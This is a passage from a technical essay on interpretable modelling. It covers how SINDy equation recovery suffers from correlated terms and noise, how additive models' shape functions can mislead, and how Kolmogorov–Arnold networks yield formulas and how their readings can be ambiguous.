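Two candidates are hard to separate whenever one rises and falls with the other in the data. Feng, Mangan and Jayadharan (2026), in *Ill-Conditioning in Dictionary-Based Dynamic-Equation Learning*, compared true and recovered equations for two simulated biological systems. One has a prey species x₁ and two predators, x₂ and x₃. The true equation for the prey is

dx₁/dt = 0.2x₁ − 0.118x₁² − 0.1x₁x₂ − 0.2x₁x₃,

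and SINDy returned

dx₁/dt = 0.119x₁³ − 0.273x₁²x₃.

The second equation is shorter and easier to read, but it contains none of the true terms. It also omits the predator x₂, so an ecologist would wrongly conclude that x₂ has no direct effect on the prey. Feng and colleagues found throughout that the wrong terms correlated strongly with the true ones they had replaced. They measured this problem with the condition number, which indicates how much a regression can magnify small errors in the data. It was about 800,000 for the terms involved in this mistake.

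In their other system, a chemical reaction network, the condition number reached about 10¹⁷ because the true rates of change of x₂ and x₃ are equal and opposite. Their sum therefore keeps a constant value C throughout a run, which makes x₁x₂ equal to Cx₁ − x₁x₃ at every moment. Even noiseless data from that run cannot distinguish the two expressions. Runs that start with different values of x₂ + x₃ would distinguish them, because C would change while the true coefficients stayed the same.

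Feng and colleagues rewrote the library in orthogonal polynomials, a standard remedy for correlated terms. This did not help consistently and sometimes made matters worse. It worked when the data followed the distribution for which the polynomials are orthogonal, which is rare in biology experiments. The researchers conclude that most of these experiments need to sample a wider range of behaviour.

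### Noise and the choice of library

SINDy is sensitive to noise mainly because it relies on derivatives. Subtracting two nearby measurements leaves a small difference but does not shrink their errors to match. In five of Basiri and Nicholson's six systems, noise of 1% in the measured values caused errors of 28% to 62% in the derivatives. With 5% noise, the errors were larger than the derivatives.

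The weak form of SINDy avoids this step. It multiplies both sides of the equation by a smooth test function φ(t) that is zero at both ends of a time window, and then integrates over the window. Integration by parts gives

∫ φ (dx/dt) dt = −∫ (dφ/dt) x dt.

The derivative now applies to φ, which the analyst chose and knows exactly, and integrating the measurements averages out much of their noise. The regression then proceeds as before, but uses an integral for each library term instead of its values. The choice of test functions affects the result, and *Fourier Weak SINDy* (2026) proposes selecting them based on the frequencies in the data.

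Basiri and Nicholson's benchmark separates the effect of the weak form from the effect of the library. One library was large and fixed, with polynomials, sines, cosines and their products. Their own method, AutoSINDy, builds the other from the data by running symbolic regression on small random samples to propose terms and dropping any that nearly duplicate a simpler one. The table shows how often each combination passed their test, which requires the equation to account for more than 99% of the variation in the derivatives on a new trajectory.

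| Library | Method of fitting | Passed at 5% noise | Passed at 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and fixed | Estimated derivatives | 35.8% | 0% |
| Large and fixed | Weak form | 25.0% | 1.7% |
| Built from the data | Estimated derivatives | 83.3% | 0% |
| Built from the data | Weak form | 91.7% | 67.5% |

The weak form helped greatly with a good library but hardly at all with a poor one. The large library also made the equations harder to read, and readability is SINDy's main attraction. For one oscillator whose true equation needs six arithmetic operations, the standard method returned equations with a median of 274 operations. Even AutoSINDy often chose wrong terms. Basiri and Nicholson score accuracy by dividing the number of true terms found by the total number of terms found, missed and wrongly added. AutoSINDy averaged 0.87 without noise and 0.59 at 20% noise.

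A smaller library is better only if it contains the right terms. Without noise, a library of plain polynomials recovered exactly the true terms of the three systems whose equations are polynomial. The large library contained the same terms but failed on one of these systems, the Duffing oscillator, because the training data covered such a narrow range that many candidate terms looked alike. But choosing polynomials requires knowing beforehand that the equation is polynomial. *Ensemble-SINDy* recommends starting with low-order polynomials and adding terms until the results are both sparse and accurate. *Machine Learning of Nonlinear Waves* (2025) warns that when the starting library is too large, combinations of surplus terms may approximate the data better than the expected equation does.

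A recovered equation does not show whether a term was missing from the library. One of Basiri and Nicholson's systems includes the term x₁ sin(x₀ + x₂), which the large library could not express. SINDy approximated it with many products of other terms and still passed the prediction test in 70.6% of runs. *Data-driven discovery of dynamical models in biology* (2025) reports a similar limit for the Oregonator, a model of an oscillating chemical reaction. SINDy recovered its equations exactly under ideal conditions but soon failed when the data were noisy, some variables were not measured or the library was incomplete.

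### Ensembles, probabilities and pretrained models

Ensemble versions of SINDy fit many equations to random subsets of the data or of the library, and keep the terms that appear often. *Identification of Differential Equations by Dynamics-Guided Weighted Weak Form with Voting* (2025) found that most of the improvement comes from varying the library. Bayesian versions produce a probability distribution over the coefficients. Both show a reader how uncertain the equation is, which accuracy scores and a single fitted equation do not. For example, if half the equations in an ensemble contain a sine and the other half a cubic, the data are not enough to determine the form.

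*Overcoming error-in-variable problem in data-driven model discovery by orthogonal distance regression* (2025) concludes that large noise remains a problem for SINDy and many of its variants, although Bayesian versions are somewhat more robust. *FoundPDE* (2026) instead uses a pretrained model to generate equations from data. In tests on reaction and diffusion equations, it recovered the correct set of terms at noise levels where SINDy and its weak form failed.

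Less noise would not remove the ambiguity between similar terms. *Learning Structured Population Models from Data with WSINDy* (2025) gave the weak form a library of closely spaced exponential functions, one of them the true death rate. Even with no noise, the method became much worse at picking the right one as the candidates became more alike. In another test, the true birth rate was proportional to 2(1 − 0.1N), so it fell as the population N grew. With noisy data, the method often replaced this expression with the constant 1.66, its value at the average population of about 1.7. The resulting equation predicted births well, but it hid the effect of crowding in a coefficient that would be wrong for a population of a different size.

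### Curves instead of terms

Additive models avoid the choice of a library by learning curves. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, give the standard form of a generalized additive model:

F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each fᵢ is a shape function, a learned curve that shows how much each value of one input adds to the output. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, the curves usually add up to the logarithm of the odds, so a contribution of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds.

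The classical method for learning the curves, backfitting, adjusts one smooth curve at a time to fit whatever the others leave unexplained. An explainable boosting machine builds its curves from small decision trees. It cycles through the inputs many times. At each input, it adds a tree that uses only that input and corrects a little of the remaining error. The trees for each input add up to a stepped curve, which can show sudden jumps that a smooth curve would blur. A neural additive model gives each input its own small neural network and adds up the outputs. The weights of these networks are no more readable than those of any MLP, but each network has only one input, so a plot of its output shows everything it computes over the plotted range.

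Many such models also include terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for pairs of inputs, which a reader can inspect as coloured maps. Explainable boosting machines learn these terms efficiently. The number of possible pairs grows from 45 for ten inputs to 190 for twenty, so designers usually keep only the most useful pairs.

In the 2015 paper *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Rich Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with pairwise terms to pneumonia records. In a now famous result, the model predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. This effect appeared in its own term, so a doctor who knows the reason for it can change that term and leave the rest of the model alone. Researchers on an earlier pneumonia project had found the same pattern in a separate set of readable rules. They decided against using their most accurate model, a neural network, partly because it might contain other dangerous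 patterns that nobody had noticed.

The curve alone did not show that the effect was misleading, since a real protective effect would have looked the same. But it made the pattern visible, so someone with medical knowledge could question it.

### How accurate are additive models?

On tables of measurements such as medical or financial records, additive models often match black-box models. Caruana and colleagues compared models by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Their additive model with pairwise terms scored 0.858, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) scored 0.846, and logistic regression scored 0.843. The developers of InterpretML, the software that includes explainable boosting machines, reported that these machines scored 0.928 on census income data, against 0.927 for XGBoost, a leading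 black-box method. Developers have an interest in such results, but a broader comparison supports them. In the 2025 paper *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine learning models on twenty tabular datasets. After 68,500 training runs, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on such data.

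The result does not extend to every task. Gao and colleagues note that additive models lack the expressive power for complex language tasks, where the meaning of a word depends on many others. It is also easy to construct a table that they cannot fit. If y = x₁x₂x₃ and the inputs are independent with mean zero, the average value of y stays zero when any one or two of them are known. Even an additive model with every pairwise term can then do no better than predict zero for every row. The good results on real tables suggest that strong effects of this kind are uncommon there.

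### A flat curve for an input that matters

A shape function can mislead even when the model is accurate and has learned the right function. Suppose that a treatment's benefit is y = x₁x₂, where x₁ is the dose and x₂ is a blood marker measured from a reference level, so that it can be negative. For any numbers a and b,

x₁x₂ = (x₁ − a)(x₂ − b) + bx₁ + ax₂ − ab.

Let a be the average dose and b the average marker level, and assume the two inputs are independent. The first term on the right then averages zero at any fixed dose and at any fixed marker level, so neither curve can represent any part of it. The main effect of the dose, which is its contribution averaged over the patients, is therefore bx₁, a straight line with slope b.

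The curve for the dose is flat in a hospital where the marker averages zero, but rises by 3 for each extra unit of dose in a hospital where it averages 3. The treatment works identically in both hospitals, and only the patients differ. The flat curve also doesn't show how the dose affects individual patients. In the first hospital, an extra unit of dose increases the benefit by 3 for a patient whose marker is 3 and reduces it by 3 for a patient whose marker is −3.

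A flat shape function therefore means that the input has no effect on average in a particular population, but the model or the outcome may still be sensitive to it. The constant 1.66 in the birth-rate equation was also an average, though the equation did not show this.

### Purifying interactions

Adding a pairwise term lets the model represent x₁x₂ exactly, but creates a new ambiguity. The identity above holds for every a and b, so each choice gives a model with the same predictions and different curves. With a = b = 0, both curves are flat and the pairwise term represents the whole product. With b = 100, the curve for the dose is extremely steep, and the pairwise term cancels most of it. Training may produce any of these versions.

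Benjamin Lengerich and colleagues proposed a remedy in the 2020 paper *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*. Their method, purification, moves everything that a single-input curve can represent out of the pairwise term. The remaining term is a pure interaction, which averages to zero along every row and column of the pairwise map.

Take a model with two yes-or-no inputs that outputs 1 only if both are "yes", and suppose that all four combinations are equally common. The output averages 0 when the first input is "no" and 0.5 when it is "yes", so the main effect of the first input is a rise of 0.5. The second input has the same main effect. Subtracting both main effects and the overall average leaves this pure interaction:

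| | Second input "no" | Second input "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| First input "no" | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| First input "yes" | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Every row and column averages zero. A model that outputs 1 if either input is "yes" has the same pure interaction with the signs reversed. The two rules otherwise differ only in their overall average.

When Lengerich and colleagues purified models trained on real datasets, some effects changed greatly, and some contradicted what the original curves appeared to show. Purification gives a unique answer only for a stated distribution of the inputs. If the second input is "yes" in 90% of cases and independent of the first, the main effect of the first rises from 0.5 to 0.9, although the model is the same. Anyone who publishes purified curves therefore has to state which population they describe.

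### Inputs that can replace one another

An additive model can be ambiguous even without interactions. One cause is concurvity, which occurs when a curve of one input can closely reproduce a curve, or a sum of curves, of other inputs. Concurvity is the additive model's equivalent of correlated library terms. Ordinary correlation checks can miss it because the relation may be nonlinear.

Suppose that x₂ always equals x₁² in the training data, and the outcome is equal to both. Three additive models fit perfectly:

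| Model | Curve for x₁ | Curve for x₂ | Prediction at x₁ = 3, x₂ = 9 | Prediction at x₁ = 3, x₂ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁² | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 0 | x₂ | 9 | 10 |
| C | 11x₁² | −10x₂ | 9 | −1 |

The curve for x₂ is flat in model A, rises in B and falls steeply in C. Tests on similar data cannot distinguish the models, but their predictions differ as soon as the two inputs stop varying together.

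In the 2023 paper *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Julien Siems and colleagues added a training penalty on correlation between the fitted curves. This reduced concurvity with little loss of accuracy and made estimates of the inputs' importance more stable. In the example, the penalty would count against model C, whose two curves cancel each other, but would not favor A over B. To learn which input matters, a researcher needs cases in which x₂ differs from x₁², or independent knowledge of how the outcome arises.

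Concurvity also makes the pneumonia model harder to repair. If the developers had deleted asthma from the records and retrained the model, other inputs that tend to accompany asthma could have taken over part of its effect. That would have spread the misleading pattern over several curves, making it harder for a doctor to recognise.

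## How does a Kolmogorov–Arnold network yield a formula?

An additive model without terms for pairs of inputs cannot represent a function such as exp(sin(πx) + y²), which multiplies an effect of x by an effect of y. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) also adds up curves of one variable, but then passes the sums through further curves. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the modern version in *KAN* as a tool for extracting formulas from data. Their co-author Max Tegmark, a physicist, promised "a formula you can write down on a T-shirt" in Quanta Magazine's *Novel Architecture Makes Neural Networks More Understandable*. Getting a formula from the trained network takes several steps, most of which involve more than reading the network.

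### The theorem and an old objection

In 1957 Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold showed that continuous functions of one variable, together with addition, are enough to build any continuous function of several variables. For n inputs between 0 and 1,

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_qp(x_p) ),

where p runs from 1 to n and q from 1 to 2n + 1. Each inner function φ_qp transforms one input, and each outer function Φ_q transforms one of the resulting sums. Two inputs require at most five sums, with ten inner functions and five outer ones. Multiplication needs only two sums, because xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. For x = 3 and y = 2, this gives (25 − 1)/4 = 6.

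The theorem expresses a function of many variables through one-variable functions, which are generally easier to learn, but it guarantees only that these functions are continuous, not that they are smooth. In 1989 Federico Girosi and Tomaso Poggio therefore called it "irrelevant in the context of networks for learning". The one-variable functions can be jagged at every scale, and Johannes Schmidt-Hieber showed in 2021 that the outer functions can be highly irregular even when f itself is smooth. A network cannot learn such a curve from a limited number of data points, and nobody could recognise it as a sine or a square.

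Liu and colleagues replaced the theorem's fixed shape with networks of any number of layers and nodes, and assumed that most functions in science are smooth and built from simple steps. This does not refute the objection, and they know of no version of the theorem that covers these deeper networks.

### Layers, curves and depth

A KAN layer computes

y_j = Σ_i φ_ji(x_i).

In a KAN, each connection from node i to node j has its own learned curve, the edge function φ_ji, and each node only adds up its inputs. In an MLP, by contrast, each connection multiplies its input by a number, and each node applies a fixed nonlinear function. Liu and colleagues describe a KAN by the number of nodes in each layer. A [2,5,1] network has two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output, so it has 2 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 15 edge functions.

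Each edge function has the form

φ(x) = w_b · x/(1 + e^(−x)) + w_s · Σ_r c_r B_r(x).

The first term is a fixed smooth ramp that makes training easier. The second is a spline, a curve made of polynomial pieces that join smoothly. Each B_r is a bump that is nonzero only over a short stretch of the x-axis, and training sets the coefficients c_r. A spline of degree k on a grid of G intervals has G + k coefficients, so a cubic spline on five intervals has eight. A reader would normally plot the curve rather than study the eight numbers, just as they would plot the curves from the small networks inside a neural additive model.

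Extra layers allow smoother curves. The function exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²)) suits a three-layer [4,2,1,1] network, which can compute the squares in its first layer, the sines in its second and the exponential in its third. In the conference version of *KAN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted a rescaled form of this function with a three-layer network and a two-layer one. The three-layer network learned smooth curves. The two-layer network had nine hidden nodes, as in the 1957 theorem (2 × 4 + 1 = 9), and some of its curves oscillated rapidly. It also fitted the data less well and began to overfit on fine grids. In this example, at least, the old objection still applied to a network with the theorem's shape.

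### From trained network to formula

Liu and colleagues demonstrate their workflow on data from exp(sin(πx) + y²), with a hypothetical user who does not know the formula.

| Step | What happens | What the user decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Train | A [2,5,1] network fits the data under a penalty that favours few active curves | The starting size and the strength of the penalty |
| 2. Prune | The software removes four of the five hidden nodes, which leaves a [2,1,1] network with three curves | The threshold for removal |
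| 3. Name | A sine, a square and an exponential replace the three curves | The names, or the list of candidates |
| 4. Refit | Further training adjusts the constants that remain | Whether the error is small enough |
| 5. Output | The software prints 1.0e^(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x)) | How to round the constants |

The penalty in the first step has two parts. The first sums the average size of each edge function's output over all the edges, which pushes unneeded curves towards zero. Liu and colleagues found this insufficient and added an entropy term, which is smaller when a few edges account for most of that sum. For two edges, the entropy is 0.69 if their shares are equal and 0.06 if one has 99%. Pruning then keeps only the hidden nodes whose largest incoming and largest outgoing curves both exceed a threshold.

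Matching a curve to a named function also requires fitting constants, because a KAN can shift and stretch its internal quantities without changing its output. The hidden node might compute z = 2 sin(πx) + 2y² + 1 instead of sin(πx) + y², with e^((z − 1)/2) as the final curve. The software therefore fits c·f(ax + b) + d to each curve, where f is the named function. Users can guess f from the plot or have the software suggest functions from a library they specify. As with SINDy, a function missing from the library cannot appear in the result.

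In the fourth step, the user knows the formula is right when the error drops to the limit of the computer's numerical precision. This test works only because the data contain no noise and come from a formula that a [2,1,1] network can represent exactly. With real measurements, the error would stop falling at the noise level, and more than one set of function names might reach that level.

Only a small part of this workflow is reading the network. After pruning, a person can see that one of the three curves is a wave, one is a parabola and one rises ever more steeply. The remaining steps are post-hoc analysis because they fit a new model (the formula) to parts of the trained network, and someone has to check that the two agree. Pruning also changes the network before anyone reads it. The strong claim for readable parameters therefore fails here, but the weak claim is well supported. Each learned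 function in a KAN has one input and one output, so a user can plot it and match it to a known function. A dense MLP would usually spread the sine and the square over many hidden units, leaving no single curve to match.

According to Liu and colleagues, another advantage of a KAN is that users can inspect its curves along the way, whereas symbolic regression tends to return either the right formula or nothing useful. They trained a KAN on exp(J₀(20x) + y²), where J₀ is a Bessel function, an oscillating function common in physics. Symbolic regression cannot find this formula unless someone lists J₀ among the building blocks. The KAN still learned the shape of J₀, though a user who did not recognise it would have only a plot.

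Recognising the curves may also not be enough to understand how they work together. In relativity, velocities u and v, measured as fractions of the speed of light, combine to give (u + v)/(1 + uv). Liu and colleagues needed five layers when they designed a KAN for this formula by hand, but pruning a trained network left only two. They realised afterwards why two were enough:

(u + v)/(1 + uv) = tanh(artanh u + artanh v).

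With u = v = 0.5, for example, both sides equal 0.8. Physicists call artanh u the rapidity, and rapidities simply add. Liu and colleagues suggest that a KAN could lead someone to discover rapidity. They also warn that squeezing information into a smaller network can make it harder to interpret.

### Multiplication nodes

Products cause the same difficulty more often, because a plain KAN can combine variables only by adding. *KAN 2.0* (2024), a follow-up by Liu and collaborators, shows a network trained on f = xy that uses two hidden nodes. It computes ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, but few readers would see this at once from a plot of parabolas and straight lines.

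*KAN 2.0* therefore adds multiplication nodes, which multiply two sums of edge functions:

node = (Σ_i φ_1i(x_i)) × (Σ_i φ_2i(x_i)).

On the same task, the new network learned to use one multiplication node with straight-line curves, which a reader can immediately recognise as a product. These nodes have no trainable parameters, so the sparsity penalty works as before.

*KAN 2.0* also changes how a curve's importance is measured. The original measure was the average size of the curve's output, but a large output does not matter if it has no effect on later curves. The new score works backwards from the network's output and credits each curve for its share in the next node. For y = (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)², in which all four inputs matter equally, the old scores were higher for x₃ and x₄, while the new scores were correctly equal. Even choosing which curves to examine therefore requires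 a feature attribution method.

Sometimes inspection leaves two plausible readings, and the user has to run an experiment to choose between them. *KAN 2.0* gives the example of relativistic mass, m = m₀/√(1 − v²/c²), with two helper inputs, β = v/c and γ = 1/√(1 − β²). The formula then reduces to m = m₀γ, but one trained network used both β and γ. Retraining without γ gave an error of 6.5 × 10⁻⁴, while retraining without β gave 2.0 × 10⁻⁶, so γ was the better input to keep. A network trained from a different random start used only γ, without either input being removed.

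### A legible energy function and a less legible matrix

The energy equations in *PH-KAN* provide both a success and a partial failure. The test case is a simulated electric motor whose state x consists of two magnetic fluxes and a momentum. The equations have the form

dx/dt = (J − R)∇H + Bu,

where H is the stored energy and ∇H its gradient, the matrix J describes how energy moves between parts of the motor, R describes losses, and B describes how the input voltages u act. One KAN learns each of the four components.

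The true energy, H, is a sum of three squares, one for each state variable. The pruned network for H had three main branches, one per variable, each roughly a parabola. A reader could correctly conclude from the network that the energy is a sum of separate, approximately quadratic terms.

*PH-KAN* was less successful with J. One entry of the true matrix is the flux φ_q, and another is −(φ_d + 0.17), where φ_d is the other flux. The pruned network correctly dropped the momentum and applied nearly linear functions to both fluxes, but then combined them into one shared quantity. A reader can see which variables matter and that their effects are roughly linear, but cannot recover the separate entries. R was even harder to interpret, because it varied with the state of the motor in the network, although the true matrix is constant.

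These errors arise because the data constrain only the combined right-hand side of the equation. If H doubles while J and R halve, every predicted derivative stays the same. *PH-KAN* attributes the poor recovery of J to more complicated trade-offs of this kind, since the method learned all four components at once. Stronger prior assumptions, such as a known R or B, are the remedy, but they require the researcher to know part of the answer. The curves were readable for every component, but those for J and R described the model accurately without matching the motor.

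### Formulas for trapped electrons

Liu and colleagues tried to extract complete formulas in a study of Anderson localisation, in which disorder in a material traps electrons. In some theoretical models, a boundary called the mobility edge separates trapped states from those that can spread. The KAN learned to classify simulated states, and the researchers then looked for a formula for the boundary. For one model, with energy E and two settings α and λ, the theory gives

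αE + 2λ − 2 = 0.

The curves looked linear or quadratic, so the hypothetical user told the software to consider only those two forms. It returned

1.52E² + 21.06αE + 0.66E + 3.55α² + 0.91α + 45.13λ − 54.45 = 0,

which classified 99.0% of states correctly. Liu and colleagues suggest deleting the small terms and rounding the coefficients to small integers. The result then depends on how the user scales the equation. Dividing by 21.06, so that αE has a coefficient of 1, gives αE + 2.14λ − 2.59 after the deletions, and rounding produces the wrong constant, −3. Scaling the equation so that λ has a coefficient of 2 makes the constant −2.41, which rounds to the correct −2. A user who did not already know the theory would have no reason to prefer the second scaling.

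A harder model has the boundary E + e^p − λ cosh p = 0, where p controls how quickly the coupling between sites fades with distance. The automatic procedure returned a long expression of nested sines, arctangents and an exponential that was 97.1% accurate. When the user guessed that p enters through a hyperbolic cosine, the formula was shorter but less accurate (96.6%), and it still did not have the form of the true equation, which scored 98.6%. Quanta Magazine reported that the KAN had determined the formula for the boundary, which is roughly fair for the simpler models but not for this one.

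Extracting a formula is difficult partly because the software tries to match each curve to a single simple function. *KAN 2.0* reports this problem with learning Lagrangians, functions from which physicists derive equations of motion. For a pendulum, the method correctly identified a cosine for the potential energy and a square for the kinetic energy, although the researchers had built the square into the starting network. For a particle moving close to the speed of light, it found the potential energy but could not identify the kinetic energy, (1 − v²)^(−1/2) − 1, because that is a function of a function. The researchers had to assume that the inner function was a square and train another small network to learn the outer one.

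The physicist Brice Ménard told Quanta Magazine that KANs are good at finding simple equations when they exist, but probably work best on problems with very few variables. Tegmark agreed but did not see this as a drawback, since most famous formulas in science involve only one or two variables.

### Accuracy, speed and sensitivity to settings

Liu and colleagues reported that KANs were more accurate than MLPs of similar size on many fitting tasks, but about equally accurate on a set of textbook physics formulas. They also found that KANs took about ten times longer to train than MLPs with the same number of parameters, which they regarded as an engineering problem.

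*KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) made a stricter comparison, giving both kinds of network the same number of parameters or arithmetic operations. This matters because splines take a lot of computation. By the paper's formulas, a connection with a cubic spline on five intervals has 11 parameters and requires about 262 operations, compared with one parameter and two operations in an MLP.

| Task | Equal parameters | Equal operations |
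|---|---|---|
| Eight symbolic formulas | KAN better on seven | About level: KAN better on two, worse on one |
| Eight image datasets | MLP better on all | MLP better on all |
| Two audio datasets | MLP better on both | MLP better on both |
| Two text datasets | MLP better on one, KAN slightly ahead on the other | MLP better on one, slightly ahead on the other |

MLPs did better on six of eight general machine learning datasets, KANs did better on one, and the two nearly tied on the other. KANs had a clear lead only on symbolic formulas, and only when both networks had the same number of parameters. The September 2025 revision of *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, a critical assessment by Hou, Ji and colleagues (2024), also found that KANs led only in symbolic regression, and that they were between 1.36 and 100 times slower than MLPs.

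Liu and colleagues proved that if a function has a KAN representation with smooth enough curves, the error of cubic splines shrinks in proportion to G⁻⁴, where G is the number of grid intervals, so doubling G cuts the error about sixteenfold. Because this rate holds however many inputs there are, they described it as beating the curse of dimensionality, the tendency for a problem to become exponentially harder as inputs are added. Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, proved that KANs do not escape the curse in general. To approximate every function in a standard class of smooth functions to a fixed, sufficiently small error, a spline KAN needs a number of coefficients that grows at least exponentially with the number of inputs. The G⁻⁴ rate comes from the structure of particular functions, and earlier theory shows that MLPs can exploit similar structure.

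Ni and colleagues also compared KANs and MLPs on sums of simple functions, varying how many inputs each function combined. KANs did much better when each function used one input, a case that a plain additive model can already represent. In their main example, built from squares, this advantage shrank sharply once the functions mixed inputs. MLPs then generally did better with very few parameters, and KANs did better with the most. On images of handwritten digits, KANs with at most 5,000 parameters classified 54.8% correctly, compared with 87.5% for MLPs. At 500,000 parameters, the figures were 97.3% and 98.6%.

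Jaraiz, Gutierrez and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction*, found a more even balance when predicting air pressure on a wing section. Their KAN, which used polynomials instead of splines, had a mean squared error of 0.0012, slightly worse than an MLP's 0.00097. But it had 6,875 parameters, compared with the MLP's 725,249, and needed about a tenth as many passes through the data. MLPs of about the KAN's size were usually slightly less accurate.

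The KAN was much harder to train, however. Jaraiz and colleagues tried 2,472 combinations of settings, such as the number of layers and the learning rate, and training converged in only 312. Even with good settings, the KAN gave poor results from some random starts, while the MLP was fairly robust to them. A scientist may therefore have to train many KANs to find one worth reading. The best one here had three inputs, two hidden layers of 25 nodes and one output. That is small for a neural network, but it requires at least 3 × 25 + 25 × 25 + 25 = 725 curves, which is a lot for a person to read.

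### Are KANs just MLPs with splines?

A reviewer of the original paper, commenting on Gunnar_Zarncke's 2024 post *KAN*, called the work "more hype than substance", arguing that KANs are MLPs with splines as activation functions (the nonlinear functions MLPs apply at their nodes) and that the paper makes almost no use of the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem. Liu and colleagues partly agree, describing KANs as "nothing more than combinations of splines and MLPs".

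The mathematics supports the objection. With straight-line pieces, a triangular bump between x = 0 and x = 2 equals

ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2),

so three hidden units of an ordinary MLP reproduce it exactly. Cubic splines work the same way with the cube of ReLU. Ni and colleagues use this fact to rewrite any spline KAN as an MLP that computes the same function. If one counts every weight, including the zeros, the number of parameters in the MLP can grow roughly as the square of the number in the KAN.

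Yu and colleagues found that the splines also account for most of the KAN's accuracy. When they gave MLPs learnable spline activations, the MLPs matched or beat KANs on all eight symbolic formulas.

Two networks can compute the same function without being equally readable, as the linear model and the four-unit network for 3a − 2b showed. Rewriting a KAN as an MLP breaks each curve into many units, which a reader would have to reassemble to recognize a sine. A KAN can therefore be easier to read than an equivalent MLP, but this doesn't show that it is more powerful.

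A network can be readable without having its curves on the connections. An MLP with learnable splines could compute exp(sin(πx) + y²) with one node that receives only x and learns a sine, another that receives only y and learns a square, and a third that adds their outputs and learns an exponential. If training had removed the other connections, a reader could follow this network as easily as a pruned KAN that computes the same function. In a dense MLP, each curve would act on a weighted mixture of all the inputs, and a reader could learn little from its shape alone. A KAN avoids such mixtures in its first layer, where each curve acts on a single input, but its later curves act on sums too, so both designs need sparsity to be readable.

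## Does a trained network have only one readable form?

Two small KANs can each multiply two positive numbers using a different formula, and a reader can follow every curve in both. One computes exp(log x + log y), and the other computes ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. For x = 2 and y = 3, both give 6. The first adds 0.693 and 1.099, then takes the exponential of their sum, 1.792.

Someone reading the first network would say that each input contributes separately on a logarithmic scale, as growth rates do, while someone reading the second would say that the output compares a sum with a difference. Each description is accurate for its own network, but the two networks give equal outputs for every pair of positive numbers, so no experiment on such numbers can favour one description over the other.

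Parameters are identifiable if only one set of values can produce the function or fit the data. The coefficients of y = 3a − 2b are identifiable from data in which a and b vary independently, because any other pair of coefficients would give different predictions. Someone who only wants to know how one network reaches its answers can ignore identifiability. It matters when a scientist treats the parameters as a finding about the data or about nature, since an equally good network might have led to a different finding.

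### How a KAN can change while its function stays the same

Liu, Chatzi and Lai (2025), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov–Arnold Network Regression Estimators*, study networks that have the form of the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem but any fixed number of units q:

f(x) = Σ_q g_q( Σ_j ψ_qj(x_j) ).

Here ψ stands for the inner functions and g for the outer ones. A KAN's internal quantities can shift and stretch without changing its output, which is why matching a curve to a named function also requires fitting constants. Requiring every inner function to average to zero rules out the shifts, but the stretching and two other freedoms remain.

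Stretching alone can mislead a reader. With a factor of 2, the first multiplication network becomes exp((2 log x + 2 log y)/2). Since 2 log x is the logarithm of x², a reader might conclude that the network squares its inputs. With a factor of −1, both inner curves fall as the inputs rise, and the outer curve falls too, so the output still rises. The slope of a single curve therefore doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the output.

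A unit with only one input allows much larger changes. It computes g(ψ(x)), and one can replace ψ(x) with h(ψ(x)) for any continuous function h that always rises or always falls, as long as the new outer function undoes h before applying g. For positive x, for example, x⁶ can be a square followed by a cube, (x²)³, or a cube followed by a square, (x³)². Pruning makes this case more likely because it can leave a hidden node with a single incoming curve.

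Finally, two units can share a contribution in any proportion if their outer functions are straight lines. Suppose an input should add x² to the output. One unit can supply all of it, each can supply half, or one can supply x² + sin x while the other supplies −sin x. In the last case, a reader would see two waves that have no effect on the output because they cancel. A penalty on the size of the curves discourages these waves, but it is the same whether one unit supplies x² or two units supply half each. The entropy term in the original KAN training penalty favours the undivided version.

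More data does not remove these ambiguities. Liu, Chatzi and Lai prove that if the true function has this form and its curves are smooth enough, the fitted function approaches the true function at a known rate as the amount of data grows. But the fitted curves may not converge even as the predictions improve, for example if a unit's sign keeps flipping from one fit to the next.

### A case with only one reading

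Liu, Chatzi and Lai also prove that if two one-unit networks compute the same function, their inner functions are the same apart from a common scale factor and added constants. Both networks must have at least two inputs whose inner functions are not constant. All the functions must be continuous, and each outer function must always rise or always fall over the range of sums it receives. If every inner function must also average zero and their total size is fixed, only the overall sign remains free.

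Let s and t be the contributions of two inputs in the first unit. The second unit's outer function is strictly monotonic, so inverting it recovers that unit's sum from the output. The sum is therefore some function h of s + t. It is also a function of the first input plus a function of the second, so h(s + t) = p(s) + q(t). Raising s by a given amount then changes h by the same amount for every t, and among continuous functions only straight lines have this property. The argument fails with a single input because there is no t to vary.

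This theorem applies to several formulas that KANs have recovered. For x and y between 1 and 10, any single unit that multiplies them and meets the conditions must use logarithms, up to scale and shift. The theorem does not cover the sum-and-difference network, which uses two units. The standard demonstration formula, exp(sin(πx) + y²), also meets the conditions, so the sine and the square found after pruning are the only possible pair for a single unit. The theorem also applies to the relativistic rule for combining velocities, tanh(artanh u + artanh v), so rapidity is the only continuous measure of velocity that turns this rule into addition, apart from its unit and zero point.

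Most KANs have more than one unit, and many have more layers than the theorem covers. Liu, Chatzi and Lai leave the case of two or more units open. Extending the proof would require ruling out linear relations between the sums that different units compute.

### Symmetries of ordinary networks

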